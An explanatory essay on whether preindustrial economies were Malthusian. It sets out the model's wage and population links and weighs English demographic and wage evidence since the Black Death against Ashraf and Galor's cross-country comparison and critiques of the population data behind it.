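# Were preindustrial economies Malthusian? The evidence from Clark, Ashraf and Galor, and historical demography

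## The Malthusian model and what it predicts

The Malthusian model describes how population and living standards regulate each other in an economy that depends on a fixed amount of land. Higher income makes the population grow, and a larger population on the same land lowers income per person. If both effects hold, an invention that makes land more productive will eventually increase the population but leave the average person no better off. Economic historians have used this reasoning to explain why average living standards may have risen little or not at all in the thousands of years before about 1800. They disagree about whether living standards did stagnate and, if so, whether the Malthusian mechanism was the cause.

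The model is named after Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman who wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) in answer to William Godwin, the Marquis de Condorcet and other writers who thought society could improve without limit. He estimated that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, as he believed the United States population had done, while the food supply grows at best by a fixed amount every 25 years. He put Britain's population at about seven million. After a century of doubling it would reach 112 million, but the land would feed only 35 million. Malthus concluded that something must hold population down, and he thought that whatever did so would also prevent any great and lasting improvement in the condition of the poor.

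Modern versions of the model drop those two ratios but keep a shorter passage about wages. Malthus supposed that food for seven million people must now feed seven and a half or eight million. Labourers are plentiful, so wages fall while food prices rise. Hard times discourage marriage, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to plough new land and manure the land they already farm, until there is as much food per person as before. Then people marry more freely and the cycle starts again. Malthus admitted that nobody had properly observed this cycle, because the surviving histories were "histories only of the higher classes". He listed the records that would test it, among them the number of marriages relative to adults, child deaths among the poor and the better off, and changes in the real price of labour. Historical demographers later spent decades assembling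 many of those records.

### The two links

Population affects the wage because land is scarce. The economic historian Gregory Clark illustrates this with a peasant who has fifty acres, in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a draft chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Working alone, the peasant does best to let cattle or sheep fend for themselves. A second worker makes dairying possible, more workers make it worth ploughing for grain, and with still more the family can grow vegetables and weed by hand. Output rises at every step, but each extra worker adds less than the one before.

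Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, turn this into an equation for the wage. Leaving out a constant, it is

w = a − αn

where w is the real wage (the wage divided by the price of a basket of goods), a is productivity (output from given amounts of land, labour and capital) and n is population. All three are natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences: a change of 0.01, or one log point, is a change of about 1 percent. The number α is the wage sensitivity, the percentage by which the real wage falls when population rises by 1 percent with technology and land unchanged. If α is 0.5, four times as many people means half the wage. The equation assumes that employers compete for workers and pay them what the last worker adds to output. For medieval England that is a strong assumption, as Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge, though they point out that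 if employers underpaid by a constant proportion the estimates of productivity growth would not change.

The other link runs from the wage back to population:

change in n per decade = e × (w − w*)

Here w* is the resting wage, at which births equal deaths. The population response, e, is how much higher income raises population growth per decade. If e is 0.1, a wage 10 percent above w* makes the population grow by about 1 percent a decade.

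The value of e reflects two responses to falling living standards. The preventive check is a fall in births, mostly through later or fewer marriages. Malthus described a labourer on eighteen pence a day who hesitates to divide it among four or five. The positive check is a rise in deaths, which Malthus saw chiefly among poor children. In the 1807 edition of the *Essay* he wrote that want of food "is never the immediate check, except in cases of actual famine"; otherwise, the immediate checks are disease and custom. He also counted causes of early death unrelated to scarcity as checks, but e includes only births and deaths that vary with the wage. A disease that kills rich and poor alike, in good years and bad, affects w* instead.

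Population follows the same path whichever check is at work. In *Malthusian Dynamism*, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth write separate equations for births and deaths and set both at 3 percent a year, or 30 per thousand people, at the resting income. If e is 0.1, a wage 10 percent above that level opens a gap of about one per thousand between births and deaths. Births might rise from 30 to 31, deaths might fall from 30 to 29, or each might move by half as much. Population and wage series look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires parish registers or similar records.

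### A worked example

If α = 0.5 and e = 0.1, an epidemic that kills half the population of an economy at rest lowers population by 69 log points and raises the wage by half of that, about 35 log points, or 41 percent. Population then grows by roughly 3.5 percent in the first decade, and the wage falls as population recovers. Each decade closes α times e, or 5 percent, of the remaining gap, so the disturbance has a half-life of about 135 years.

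| Years after the epidemic | Population (before = 100) | Real wage (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 141 |
| 50 | 58 | 131 |
| 100 | 66 | 123 |
| 200 | 78 | 113 |
| 300 | 86 | 108 |

The nearest real case is the Black Death, which reached England in 1348. The table shows how slowly a perfectly Malthusian economy can adjust. Three centuries after the epidemic, wages are still 8 percent above where they started.

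The same equations describe the effect of better technology. If productivity rises once by 10 log points, the wage at first rises by the same amount. Population then grows until the wage is back at its old level, which with α at 0.5 takes 20 log points of population growth, or about 22 percent more people. Fifty years after the invention, though, workers still have more than three quarters of the original gain, and several generations are better off before it fades.

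Productivity that keeps growing leads somewhere else. Suppose it rises by 1 percent every decade. The wage starts to climb and population growth picks up, until people are multiplying just fast enough to offset the improvement. That requires population growth of 2 percent a decade, and with e at 0.1 the population grows that fast only when the wage is 20 log points, about 22 percent, above its resting level. There it stays for as long as productivity keeps growing at that rate. Writing g for productivity growth per decade, the rule is

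w − w* = g ÷ (αe)

David Ricardo described the idea without algebra in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He wrote that wages tend towards their natural rate, but that in an improving society they may "for an indefinite period, be constantly above it", because one increase in the demand for labour can follow another.

The size of e therefore matters. If e is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the half-life drops to about 24 years and the 22 percent premium to 4 percent, so wages would stagnate. When population responds only weakly to wages, they can drift for centuries. Critics of the model have often pointed to long periods of prosperity, such as those of ancient Rome and Song China. Bouscasse and colleagues reply that, with one set of their estimates for England, productivity growth of 3 percent a decade would double the wage in the long run, so such periods are compatible with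 the model. That seems right, but it also makes the model harder to refute, because if wages can double and stay high for centuries, a high wage in any particular century is weak evidence against it.

Steady productivity growth raises the wage only until the premium reaches its full size, after which the wage is flat. For the wage to keep rising, productivity growth must speed up, or α, e or the resting wage must shift.

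### Where the wage comes to rest

The equilibrium wage, w*, depends on what determines births and deaths at a given income, not on technology. War, dirt and disease raise the death rate, which leaves fewer people on the land and raises the wage of those who survive. Better hygiene lowers the wage by reducing deaths. Customs that delay marriage also raise the wage, but without shortening lives. Clark notes that when births and deaths balance, life expectancy is the inverse of the birth rate, so 33 births per thousand people a year means an average life of 30 years, and 20 per thousand means 50.

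Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, derive the resting level of income from parents' choices. Each adult divides income between personal consumption and surviving children, and always spends the same share on children. Suppose raising a child costs 25 units of income and the share is a quarter. An adult with an income of 120 spends 30 on children and raises 1.2 of them (each child has one parent, to keep the algebra simple), so the next generation is 20 percent larger. With more people on the same land, income per person falls. Population stops growing when income reaches 100, because a quarter of that pays for exactly one child. Resting income is therefore the cost of a child divided by the share of income spent on children, here 25 ÷ 0.25. A better plough changes neither number, so it doesn't change resting income. If the cost of raising a child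 rises to 30 units, resting income rises to 120.

This leads to their prediction that places with better land or more advanced technology should have denser populations in the long run, but not higher incomes, other things being equal. That qualification matters because countries that differ in the cost of children or in marriage customs can differ in income for reasons unrelated to technology. Income also adjusts quickly in this version of the model. Parents with 10 percent more income raise 10 percent more children, so with α at 0.5, half of any gap between income and its long-run level closes in one generation. The speed of adjustment doesn't affect that long-run level, only how soon a country should reach it.

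In the formula, resting income can be well above bare survival. People confuse the two largely because writers use "subsistence" both for the minimum a person needs to stay alive and for the income at which a population holds steady. Ricardo clearly meant the second. His natural wage was the one that let labourers keep up their numbers "without either increase or diminution", and he thought it depended on habit. He wrote that an English labourer would consider a wage too low to support a family if it bought only potatoes and a mud cabin, though people in other countries lived on that much.

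Clark defines subsistence as the income at which population is stable, which can be well above what a person needs to survive. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so by this definition income was at subsistence both times. Yet an unskilled farm worker's daily wage was worth about eighteen pounds of wheat around 1400 and nine around 1650, while two pounds a day would keep a labourer alive and fit for work. The margin was smaller than those figures suggest, because the wage also had to feed a family and pay for fuel, clothes and shelter. Clark treats the high wage of 1400 as an equilibrium, but Bouscasse and colleagues treat the recurrent plagues of the period as shocks that kept pushing the population down, which would make the same wage a long departure from equilibrium.

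### Three claims under one name

People who call preindustrial economies Malthusian may mean that the two links operated, that living standards had no long-run trend, or that most people lived near the survival minimum. The online textbook CORE Econ attributes the third claim to Malthus, saying that in the long run most people would earn enough to "keep them alive, and no more", but *The Malthusian Trap*, an introductory essay on the forum LessWrong, says the model "describes relationships, not prespecified levels". The debate over Clark's book, the strongest modern statement that living standards had no upward trend, shows why it helps to separate these claims. Robert Allen's *A Review of Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms* (2008) lists the Malthusian equilibrium and the unchanging standard of living as separate propositions, and adds that Clark puts that standard above subsistence. Clark's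 *In defense of the Malthusian interpretation of history* (2008) also gives separate answers to critics who say incomes rose before 1800 and critics who say the model does not fit Europe.

None of the three implies the others. The links can operate while wages rise for centuries, if productivity growth is speeding up or marriage customs are changing. Wages can be flat without the links if neither technology nor population changes much. An economy can also have both the links and flat wages, but with wages at a comfortable level.

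Showing that the links operated requires evidence that wages responded to population and that population responded to wages. A correlation between the two is not enough, because better technology raises both at once and can hide the downward effect of population on wages. Epidemics are more informative because they change the population for reasons that have little to do with wages that year. Evidence for the effect of wages on population comes from marriages, births and deaths in good and bad times. Testing for a long-run trend means comparing wages, diets or the heights of skeletons many centuries apart, using measures that mean the same thing in both periods. Testing whether people lived near subsistence means comparing the food, fuel and clothing a family could buy with what it needed to stay alive. A wage index can't show this, because it measures only changes relative to a base year.

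## Population and wages in England from the Black Death to 1800

England offers the closest test of both links because its clergy recorded baptisms, marriages and burials long before the first census in 1801. Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, ordered every parish to keep a register in 1538. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield used the registers to reconstruct the country's population in *The Population History of England 1541–1871* (1981).

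Local volunteers counted the entries in 404 registers, from about 4 percent of England's parishes. Wrigley and Schofield corrected the counts for gaps, for babies who died before baptism and for religious dissenters who avoided the parish church, and scaled them up to the whole country. This gave them births, deaths and marriages, but not the size of the population. To find that, they started from the 1871 census and worked backwards five years at a time, a method they called back projection. The population of 1866 is that of 1871, minus the children born in between, plus the people who died and the net number who emigrated. Since the census recorded ages, they could follow each age group back as it grew younger. The method's weak points are migration, which nobody recorded, and the number of very old people, who had no survivors five years later to count back from, so Wrigley and Schofield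 had to estimate both.

In 1997 Wrigley, Davies, Oeppen and Schofield revised the work in *English Population History from Family Reconstitution 1580–1837*. They linked the register entries of individual families in 26 parishes, which let them measure things that can't be calculated from totals, such as a woman's age at marriage and the gaps between her children. They also recalculated the national series with a more flexible projection method, but the population totals changed by only a few percent. England's population grew from fewer than three million in 1541 to more than five million in the 1650s, fell slightly in the late seventeenth century, and reached about 8.7 million in 1801.

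People married late in early seventeenth-century England, men at about 27 on average and women at about 25 for a first marriage. Many people never married, and few women had children outside marriage, so a change in marriage habits had a large effect on births. When population growth accelerated in the eighteenth century, rising fertility contributed more than falling mortality, and fertility rose largely because women were marrying younger. Wrigley showed, in what *Forgotten family* (Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf, 2023) calls a classic contribution, that marriage and fertility varied with economic conditions as the preventive check predicts. The fit was loose, though, because in the 1981 book the long swings in marriage trailed those in real wages by decades, which is hard to explain if couples were responding to conditions they could see.

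### Wages after the Black Death

Parish registers begin too late to cover the Black Death. For the period before 1540, Clark used manorial records, including small per-head payments called tithing pennies, to trace how the population of individual villages and manors changed. These records don't give the national total, which Clark estimated by assuming that productivity did not change between 1520 and 1540. Bouscasse and colleagues want to measure productivity, so they use Clark's village trend but estimate the total without that assumption.

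Between 1300 and 1450, as plague kept returning, England's population halved and the real wages of unskilled building workers rose steeply. Between 1450 and 1600, population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. When these wages are plotted against population by decade, a single downward-sloping line fits most of this history, as it should if population was moving wages while productivity stayed constant.

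To measure the slope, Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death outweighed all other influences on wages and population in those years. They divide the rise in the log wage by the fall in log population and get an α of 0.70, so a 10 percent fall in population raises the wage by about 7 percent. They skip the 1350s because landlords were trying to hold wages down. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages at their pre-plague level. It may have had some effect for a few years, but wages had risen strongly by the 1360s. A comparison with the 1350s could therefore have understated α.

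A slope estimated from one epidemic may not hold for centuries, so Bouscasse and colleagues also estimate it from the whole period, with an equation for how population responded to wages, and get very similar results. They conclude that population explains almost all of the large wage movements before 1600, which seems slightly overstated. With α at 0.70, halving the population raises the wage by about 62 percent, but the builders' wage rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440. Something else must have contributed, perhaps cheaper capital or a gain in productivity that later disappeared. It is hard to dispute that a smaller population raised wages, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

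Once α is known, log productivity can be calculated from the wage equation as the log wage plus α times log population. If wages and population were the same in 1630 as in 1300, productivity was the same too. During the seventeenth century, the points for wages and population move off their earlier line, and England begins to support more people at a given wage. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth averaged zero before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent a decade after 1810. The 2 percent figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 4 percent. Their simplest calculation gives 4 percent because it leaves out capital and so counts growth in the capital stock as productivity growth.

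Their estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 is uncertain, and growth of up to 1 percent a decade would also fit the evidence. They note that world population growth between 1200 and 1500 suggests productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade, which is well within their range and would have raised productivity by about 15 percent over 350 years. The date when growth began is also uncertain. In their simplest calculation, the chance that it began before 1640 is 59 percent, though their fuller versions strongly favour 1600.

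These figures lead to a Malthusian explanation of eighteenth-century wages. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 although productivity was rising. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that rapid population growth held wages down, whereas Friedrich Engels thought employers had taken the gains of early industry. The population explanation follows from Bouscasse and colleagues' value of α and is not a new test of it, because they calculate productivity as whatever the wage and population figures leave unexplained.

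### Why Clark's productivity series looks different

Clark had already published a productivity series for the same centuries, and by his figures England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. He wrote that the series, unless mismeasured, implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the preindustrial economy. Bouscasse and colleagues, by contrast, find that productivity was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Robert Allen's estimate for agriculture alone, in *English and Welsh Agriculture, 1300–1850* (2005), shows a rise of 162 percent.

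Clark's method for measuring productivity is sound in principle. If an economy gets more from the same land, labour and capital, it can pay more for them, so a weighted average of real wages, rents and returns on capital should track productivity. When plague raises wages, rents should fall, and the two changes should roughly cancel out. The method needs good figures for rents, which are hard to find before 1650 because feudal tenants and landlords had complicated arrangements. Rents fall by 32 percent between 1250 and 1500 in Clark's 2010 series but rise by 45 percent in his 2016 revision. If rents rise along with wages while the population is collapsing, the calculation will show a surge in productivity.

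Bouscasse and colleagues trace other parts of the gap to Clark's weights. He took them from the previous period instead of averaging across the change, and he based them on assumptions about factor payments, such as a constant 300 days of work a year. They also found an error in the 2010 series that created a false drop of 25 log points between 1540 and 1550. Clark corrected the error in 2016. Their series avoids the rent problem before 1760 by inferring rents from the model, so it isn't evidence of what landlords actually received. Still, wages and population are among the best-measured series for these centuries, and a method that relies mainly on them seems safer.

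### Did wages move births and deaths?

The second link is harder to test because causation runs both ways. A wave of deaths raises wages by making workers scarce, but high wages should also reduce deaths, so a simple correlation between wages and deaths mixes the two effects.

In *Was Malthus Right?*, Nicolini (2006) addresses this with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts birth, death and marriage rates and the real wage in each year from their values in the previous four. He then traces how these variables change after an unexpected wage rise of typical size. Because of the length of pregnancy, births can't respond to a wage change within the same year, which helps him separate cause from effect. He combines the Cambridge Group's series with the wages of London labourers, and estimates the equations separately for 1541–1640, 1641–1740 and 1741–1840.

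In the century before 1640, higher wages reduced deaths over the next ten years by a total of 17 percent of a normal year's deaths. After 1640 the effect was only about 2 percent, an increase in one century and a decrease in the next, and too small to distinguish from zero. Higher wages raised births by a total of 5 percent of a normal year's births in the century before 1640 and 11 percent in the next century, but lowered them by almost 9 percent after 1740. Nicolini concludes that the positive check disappeared during the seventeenth century and the preventive check before 1740. *Was Malthus right?* (Nicolini 2007), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion without the marriage series.

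In the earlier version of Nicolini's paper, a rise in wages led within two years to 1.4 extra births per thousand people but fewer than 0.6 extra marriages over the whole period studied. New couples could hardly have had all the extra children, so Nicolini infers that married couples were deliberately spacing births. Better-fed women might also have conceived more easily. Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf (2012), in *Malthus in the Bedroom*, used family-level records and found that higher living standards shortened the gap between births. This held among the rich, who had enough to eat in bad years, so better nutrition is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

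Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, analysed the same period with Clark's wage series and several time-series methods. Real wages kept returning to a stable level until the end of the eighteenth century, as a Malthusian would expect. But they found no positive check, and they date the breakdown of the preventive check to the mid-seventeenth century, nearly a hundred years before Nicolini does. If they are right, wages stayed within their old range for more than a century with neither check working to keep them there.

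Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda (2011) turned to more detailed records in *The Preventive Check in Medieval and Pre-industrial England*. For the Middle Ages they used merchets, the fines that unfree peasants paid for a lord's permission to marry off a daughter. On twenty manors of the bishops of Winchester between 1269 and 1347, a 10 percent rise in the price of wheat reduced the number of small fines by about 5 percent over two years. Large fines, which wealthier families paid, rose by 4 percent. When bread was expensive, poor families had to postpone weddings and sell land, and better-off neighbours could buy that land to set up their own children. The poorest cottagers seldom paid merchets, so the records contain little information about them.

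Kelly and Ó Gráda analysed Wrigley and Schofield's 404 parishes separately for 1540 to 1800 instead of adding them up. This gave them far more observations and allowed the response to wages to differ from place to place. They found a strong effect of wages on marriages up to 1800, where studies of the national totals had found little effect. The effect on births grew in the early eighteenth century and disappeared in the late eighteenth.

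They also found the positive check in the Middle Ages. On the Winchester manors, a 10 percent rise in wheat prices increased inheritances, a stand-in for deaths, by about 2.5 percent in the same year and again in the next. Kelly and Ó Gráda report in *Living standards and mortality since the middle ages* (2013) that living standards strongly affected deaths at all levels from unfree tenants to the nobility, but that this effect had weakened considerably in the parishes after 1540.

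The positive check was strong in the Middle Ages and faint or absent by the middle of the seventeenth century. The studies disagree much more about the preventive check. The parish evidence deserves more weight on marriages, because a small response is easier to detect in hundreds of places than in one national total. But marriages matter to the Malthusian model only if they change the number of births, and both Nicolini and Kelly and Ó Gráda find that the effect of wages on births had disappeared by the late eighteenth century. In *Malthus and the Industrial Revolution*, Rathke and Sarferaz (2014) let the responses change gradually instead of splitting the period at fixed dates, and find that wages influenced population growth until the nineteenth century.

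Nicolini noted that fertility rose in the eighteenth century while wages were flat or falling, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting preventive check. Bouscasse and colleagues offer a possible explanation: daily wages were flat, but people were working more days and so earning more per year. When they allow for this, their model reproduces most of the population growth between 1740 and 1860. The explanation depends on evidence about days worked, which is disputed.

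Most of these tests also measure responses over only a few years. Couples who put off a wedding in a bad year may marry two years later, so the short-run response can exaggerate the lasting one. The tests would also barely detect a slow change in customs after decades of prosperity. Researchers have to estimate the whole cycle, from wages to population and back to wages, to learn how strongly population changes held wages in place.

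### A weak pull

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate e, the population response, at 0.03 if the number of days people worked each year stayed constant, and at 0.09 if it varied. With e at 0.03, the 161 percent rise in wages between 1270 and 1440 added only about 3 percentage points to population growth per decade. With α at 0.70, this response closes about 2 percent of any gap between the wage and its long-run level in ten years. Half the gap closes in 356 years with constant days and 115 years with varying days. Economic historians call such a slow return to the long-run wage weak homeostasis.

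Other estimates for England also imply slow adjustment. Lee and Anderson (2002), in *Malthus in State Space*, and Crafts and Mills both start in 1540, but their half-lives differ by a factor of four. Deseau (2023), in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, built a model of marriage, fertility and survival using responses measured in earlier studies of England. Separately, he used historical data from many countries to estimate how quickly income or population returned to each country's own long-run level.

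| Estimate | Place and period | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Bouscasse and colleagues, constant days | England, 1250–1760 | 356 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, varying days | England, 1250–1760 | 115 |
| Lee and Anderson | England, from 1540 | 107 |
| Crafts and Mills | England, from 1540 | 431 |
| Deseau, model | England | 112 |
| Deseau, income per person | 11 countries, 1000–1800 | 121 |
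| Deseau, population | 18 countries, 1000–1750 | 125 |

The half-life estimates are more uncertain than their agreement around 110 to 125 years suggests. The likely range for the income estimate is 72 to 391 years, and Deseau's model gives 64 years with the high responses from the English literature and 230 years with the low ones. Half-lives also differ between countries, and Spain's appears to be under 50 years.

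The main dissenters, Jakob Madsen and colleagues (2019), studied 17 countries between 1470 and 1870 and found half-lives of only 11 to 29 years. Deseau notes that they filled gaps in their data by interpolation and used a different statistical method. He adds that random errors in historical figures tend to make recovery look faster than it was, because an overestimate in one century seems to correct itself in the next. That favours the slower estimates, although an unnoticed change in a country's resting income could make recovery look slower than it was.

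Valencia is a case outside England in which the population fell for reasons unrelated to wages. In 1609, Spain expelled the Moriscos, who were Muslim converts to Christianity and their descendants. *Economic Dynamics in the Malthusian Era* (Chaney and Hornbeck, 2016) documents that Valencia's population then recovered very slowly.

Wages returned to their old level by about 1600, as the Malthusian model predicts, but the estimated response of population growth to wages, e, is too small to explain this alone. To double between 1450 and 1600, the population had to grow by nearly 5 percent a decade. If e is 0.03, even the peak wages of the 1440s would have added only about 3 percentage points to that rate, and less as wages fell. If e is 0.09, the contribution is larger but still shrinks as wages fall. Much of the population recovery must have had another cause, most plausibly the easing of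 the plagues and other population losses that Bouscasse and colleagues find from the early fourteenth century until about 1500. The fall in wages is therefore good evidence of population's effect on wages, but much weaker evidence that wages controlled population.

A more basic difficulty with the estimate of 0.03 is that its 95 percent interval, −0.06 to 0.12, contains zero. If e were zero, wages would have no effect on population growth, and nothing in the model would bring wages back after a shock. Bouscasse and colleagues can't exclude that possibility when they hold working days constant, but they can when days vary, because the interval is then 0.05 to 0.14. In this study, the English case for the second link therefore depends heavily on how many days a year people worked.

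Even a weak pull toward equilibrium can matter over a long enough period. After a thousand years, less than 1 percent of a disturbance remains if its half-life is 115 years, and about 14 percent remains if its half-life is 356 years.

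## Ashraf and Galor's comparison of countries, 1 to 1500 CE

If wages take centuries to return to their long-run level, the English records may be too short to show what that level is. Comparing countries is one way around this problem, because some regions took up farming thousands of years before others, so even a slow adjustment had time to remove most of the early gains in income. Ashraf and Galor compare population density and income per person across countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 to test whether more productive places became more densely populated but no richer.

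### How the comparison works

Ashraf and Galor could not simply rank countries by technology, because population may also affect technology. The economist Ester Boserup argued in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965) that population pressure leads people to farm more intensively. If she was right, a country might be advanced because it was crowded. So they needed a stand-in for technology, one that later population could not have influenced.

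Ashraf and Galor chose the number of years since the Neolithic transition, a region's change from hunting and gathering to settled farming. In *Guns, Germs and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued that early farmers gained a lasting head start because they could feed people who did not grow food, and those people developed writing, technology, cities and states. The economist Louis Putterman had estimated when most people within each modern country's borders began to live mainly from farming. Ashraf and Galor checked his dates against archaeological scores for technology in 143 countries. A farming history 10 percent longer was associated with scores in the year 1000 that were about 4 percent higher for communications and transport, but less than 1 percent higher for industry. The scores are crude, and the one for industry has only three levels (neither pottery nor metalwork, pottery alone,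 or both).

For land productivity, they combined the share of a country's land that is arable with an index of how well its soil and temperature suit farming. Both measures describe modern conditions, so they had to assume that differences between countries have changed little in 2,000 years. That is reasonable for soil and temperature but less so for arable land, which people create by clearing forests and draining marshes. A country may have more arable land today because it was crowded in 1500.

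The basic equation is

log density = constant + b × log(years since transition) + c × log(land productivity) + controls

In the density equation, b is the percentage by which density rises when a country has had 1 percent more time since the transition, and c is the percentage by which it rises when land is 1 percent more productive. The equation controls for latitude, access to coasts and rivers, and continent, so the estimates come from comparing countries within the same continent. A second equation replaces density with income per person. The Malthusian prediction is that b and c are positive for density and close to zero for income.

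Something else, such as people's skills, might have caused both early farming and dense settlement, so Ashraf and Galor use instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only through the cause under study. Their instruments are the numbers of domesticable wild plant and animal species native to each region in prehistory. Each extra animal species is associated with a farming history about 7 percent longer, and each extra plant species with one about 1 percent longer. They then estimate the effect of early farming using only the variation in farming dates that these species numbers predict.

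The instruments are valid only if the wild species had no other effect on population in 1500. Ashraf and Galor argue that crops and livestock spread to regions with better soils and climates, so it stopped mattering where their wild ancestors had lived. The argument is weaker for the Americas, which had no cattle or horses until Europeans brought them, but the continent controls remove much of that difference. The estimates from using plants and animals as separate instruments are statistically compatible, though this check would miss a flaw that both instruments share.

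The population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and the income figures from Angus Maddison's *The World Economy: Historical Statistics* (2003).

### Results for 1500

| Outcome in 1500 | Countries | Effect of 1% more time since the transition | Effect of 1% higher land productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 147 | 1.09% | 0.58% |
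| Density, countries with data on wild species | 96 | 1.39% | 0.57% |
| Density, same countries, with the instrument | 96 | 2.08% | 0.57% |
| Density, countries with income data | 31 | 1.34% | 0.58% |
| Income per person | 31 | 0.16% | 0.04% |

The average country had been farming for about 4,900 years. By the first estimate, starting 500 years earlier would have raised its population density by about 11 percent. The head start mattered more at earlier dates. Having farmed for 1 percent longer went with 1.48 percent higher density in the year 1000 and 1.93 percent in the year 1. Ashraf and Galor take this to mean that the benefits of early farming diminished over time.

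The income estimate is much smaller than the density estimate, but it is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.136 and a 95 percent interval from about −0.1 to 0.4. The central estimate of 0.16 implies that a country with twice as long a history of farming was 12 percent richer, while the density estimate implies that it was two and a half times as densely populated. At the top of the interval, it would have been about a third richer. Ashraf and Galor correctly describe the effect on income as not significantly different from zero, but the data are also consistent with a fairly large effect.

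The wage equation, w = a − αn, gives a rough estimate of how countries divided their productivity advantage between more people and higher incomes. If α was 0.70 everywhere, as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England, about 15 percent of the advantage went into income and the rest into population. At the top of the interval for income, its share is about 30 percent. A small income advantage would not contradict the Malthusian model if productivity was still growing.

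The evidence on land is stronger. The effect of land productivity on income has a 95 percent interval from about −0.01 to 0.09 percent, far below the 0.58 percent effect on density. If the income figures are sound, better land seems to have supported more people with very little gain in income per person.

Ashraf and Galor could not use the instrument for income because they had income data for only 31 countries. The number of useful wild species varies mostly between world regions, and those countries offer too little of that variation. The income result is therefore a correlation, even though the Malthusian prediction is most distinctive for income. Ashraf and Galor also believe that errors in Putterman's dates explain why the density effect rises from 1.39 to 2.08 with the instrument. If so, the same errors would make the income effect look too small. Raising the income effect in the same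 proportion gives about 0.24.

Comparing countries within continents also affects the result. Putterman had found that countries with longer farming histories had higher incomes in 1500. Ashraf and Galor call this result spurious because it disappears once they add continent controls. The controls are sensible because continents differ in many ways besides their farming histories, but they also remove the comparisons between continents, where differences in farming history are likely to be largest. The remaining comparisons draw on a narrow group of countries, since 16 of the 31 are European and only Egypt and Morocco are African.

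The pattern is similar when a direct score for technology replaces farming history. In the year 1000, a 1 percent higher score was associated with 4.3 percent higher population density across 140 countries and 0.06 percent higher income across 26. In the year 1, it was associated with 0.68 percent higher income across 29 countries, with a standard error of 0.43. That income effect is large enough to matter, but the effect on density in the same countries was about eleven times as large.

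### Could migration explain the pattern?

Migration could make productive places denser but no richer even if births and deaths did not respond to income. If people can move freely to wherever wages are highest, a region with better technology attracts newcomers until its wage falls to the level elsewhere. Ashraf and Galor point out that the two explanations differ in how wages should change over time. If only migration is at work, better technology in one region raises wages everywhere, because that region draws workers away from the others. In the Malthusian model, any such rise is temporary.

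To tell them apart, Ashraf and Galor compared the change in each country's technology score between 1000 BCE and 1 CE with the changes in its density and income over the next thousand years. Using changes also removes the influence of a country's fixed characteristics, such as its position on a coast. Across 126 countries, a 1 percent larger increase in technology went with about 1.7 percent more growth in density. In the 26 countries with income data, the same increase went with 0.07 percent more growth in income, with a standard error of 0.27.

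Both explanations predict that last result, but they differ on the general trend, where the estimate supports the Malthusian explanation. Apart from the effect of technology, income fell by about 4 percent over the millennium, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 15 percent to a rise of about 9 percent. A large worldwide rise in income therefore looks unlikely, though Maddison's figures might not have shown one, because they are estimates for two dates from which very few records of income survive.

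Free movement between continents is implausible for these centuries. Movement between neighbouring countries is more plausible and could have kept incomes similar within Europe while births and deaths determined the region's overall income. The test addresses migration without a Malthusian response, so it can't show how much each contributed when both were present.

### The population atlas

McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases. He and Jones told readers, "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2023) describes many of their estimates as "little more than guesses". In an interview with the Long Now Foundation, Guinnane said that McEvedy and Jones had acknowledged the limits of their work. He mainly criticizes the economists who later treated the estimates as data.

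The working-paper version, Guinnane (2021), gives many examples. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, but their population series starts in 400 BCE. They gave Afghanistan exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900. For 35 percent of countries, they had the population double between the years 1 and 1000. Ashraf and Galor rely on those growth figures when they test whether technology predicts later growth in density.

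Population figures can be wrong even for a well-documented country. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the population of England and Wales grew by 0.26 percent a year between 1650 and 1700, but Wrigley and Schofield's reconstruction shows a slight decline. An error of that size hardly matters in a comparison between countries whose densities differ many times over. Random errors would not bias the results much either. Population is the outcome variable, so random errors in it mainly make the estimates less precise.

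The more serious problem is that where McEvedy and Jones lacked records, they often guessed a population from how many people they thought that type of economy could support. They based Poland's population before the fourteenth century on general ideas about likely densities. Collins's *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology* discusses Mexico, where other researchers had proposed 18 to 30 million people. McEvedy and Jones rejected these estimates as out of line with populations at "comparable levels of culture". If they gave advanced societies more people because they were advanced, then a correlation between technology and density partly reflects their own assumption. The instrument can't solve this, because regions with many domesticable species tended to farm early, and a researcher guessing from the type of economy would give them larger populations whether or not they had them.

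The sample also has fewer independent observations than countries. McEvedy and Jones divided Africa into only 12 regions, and Ashraf and Galor assumed that every modern country in a region had the same population density. Guinnane calls these countries clones, and they make up about three quarters of the sample in Africa and in the Western Hemisphere. To show how wrong the assumption can be, he cites the American Midwest in 1900, where Ohio had 204 people per square mile and North Dakota had nine. Counting clones as independent observations also makes the published margins of error too narrow. When Guinnane dropped the clones from Ashraf and Galor's analysis, the main effect remained statistically significant, but its size changed greatly.

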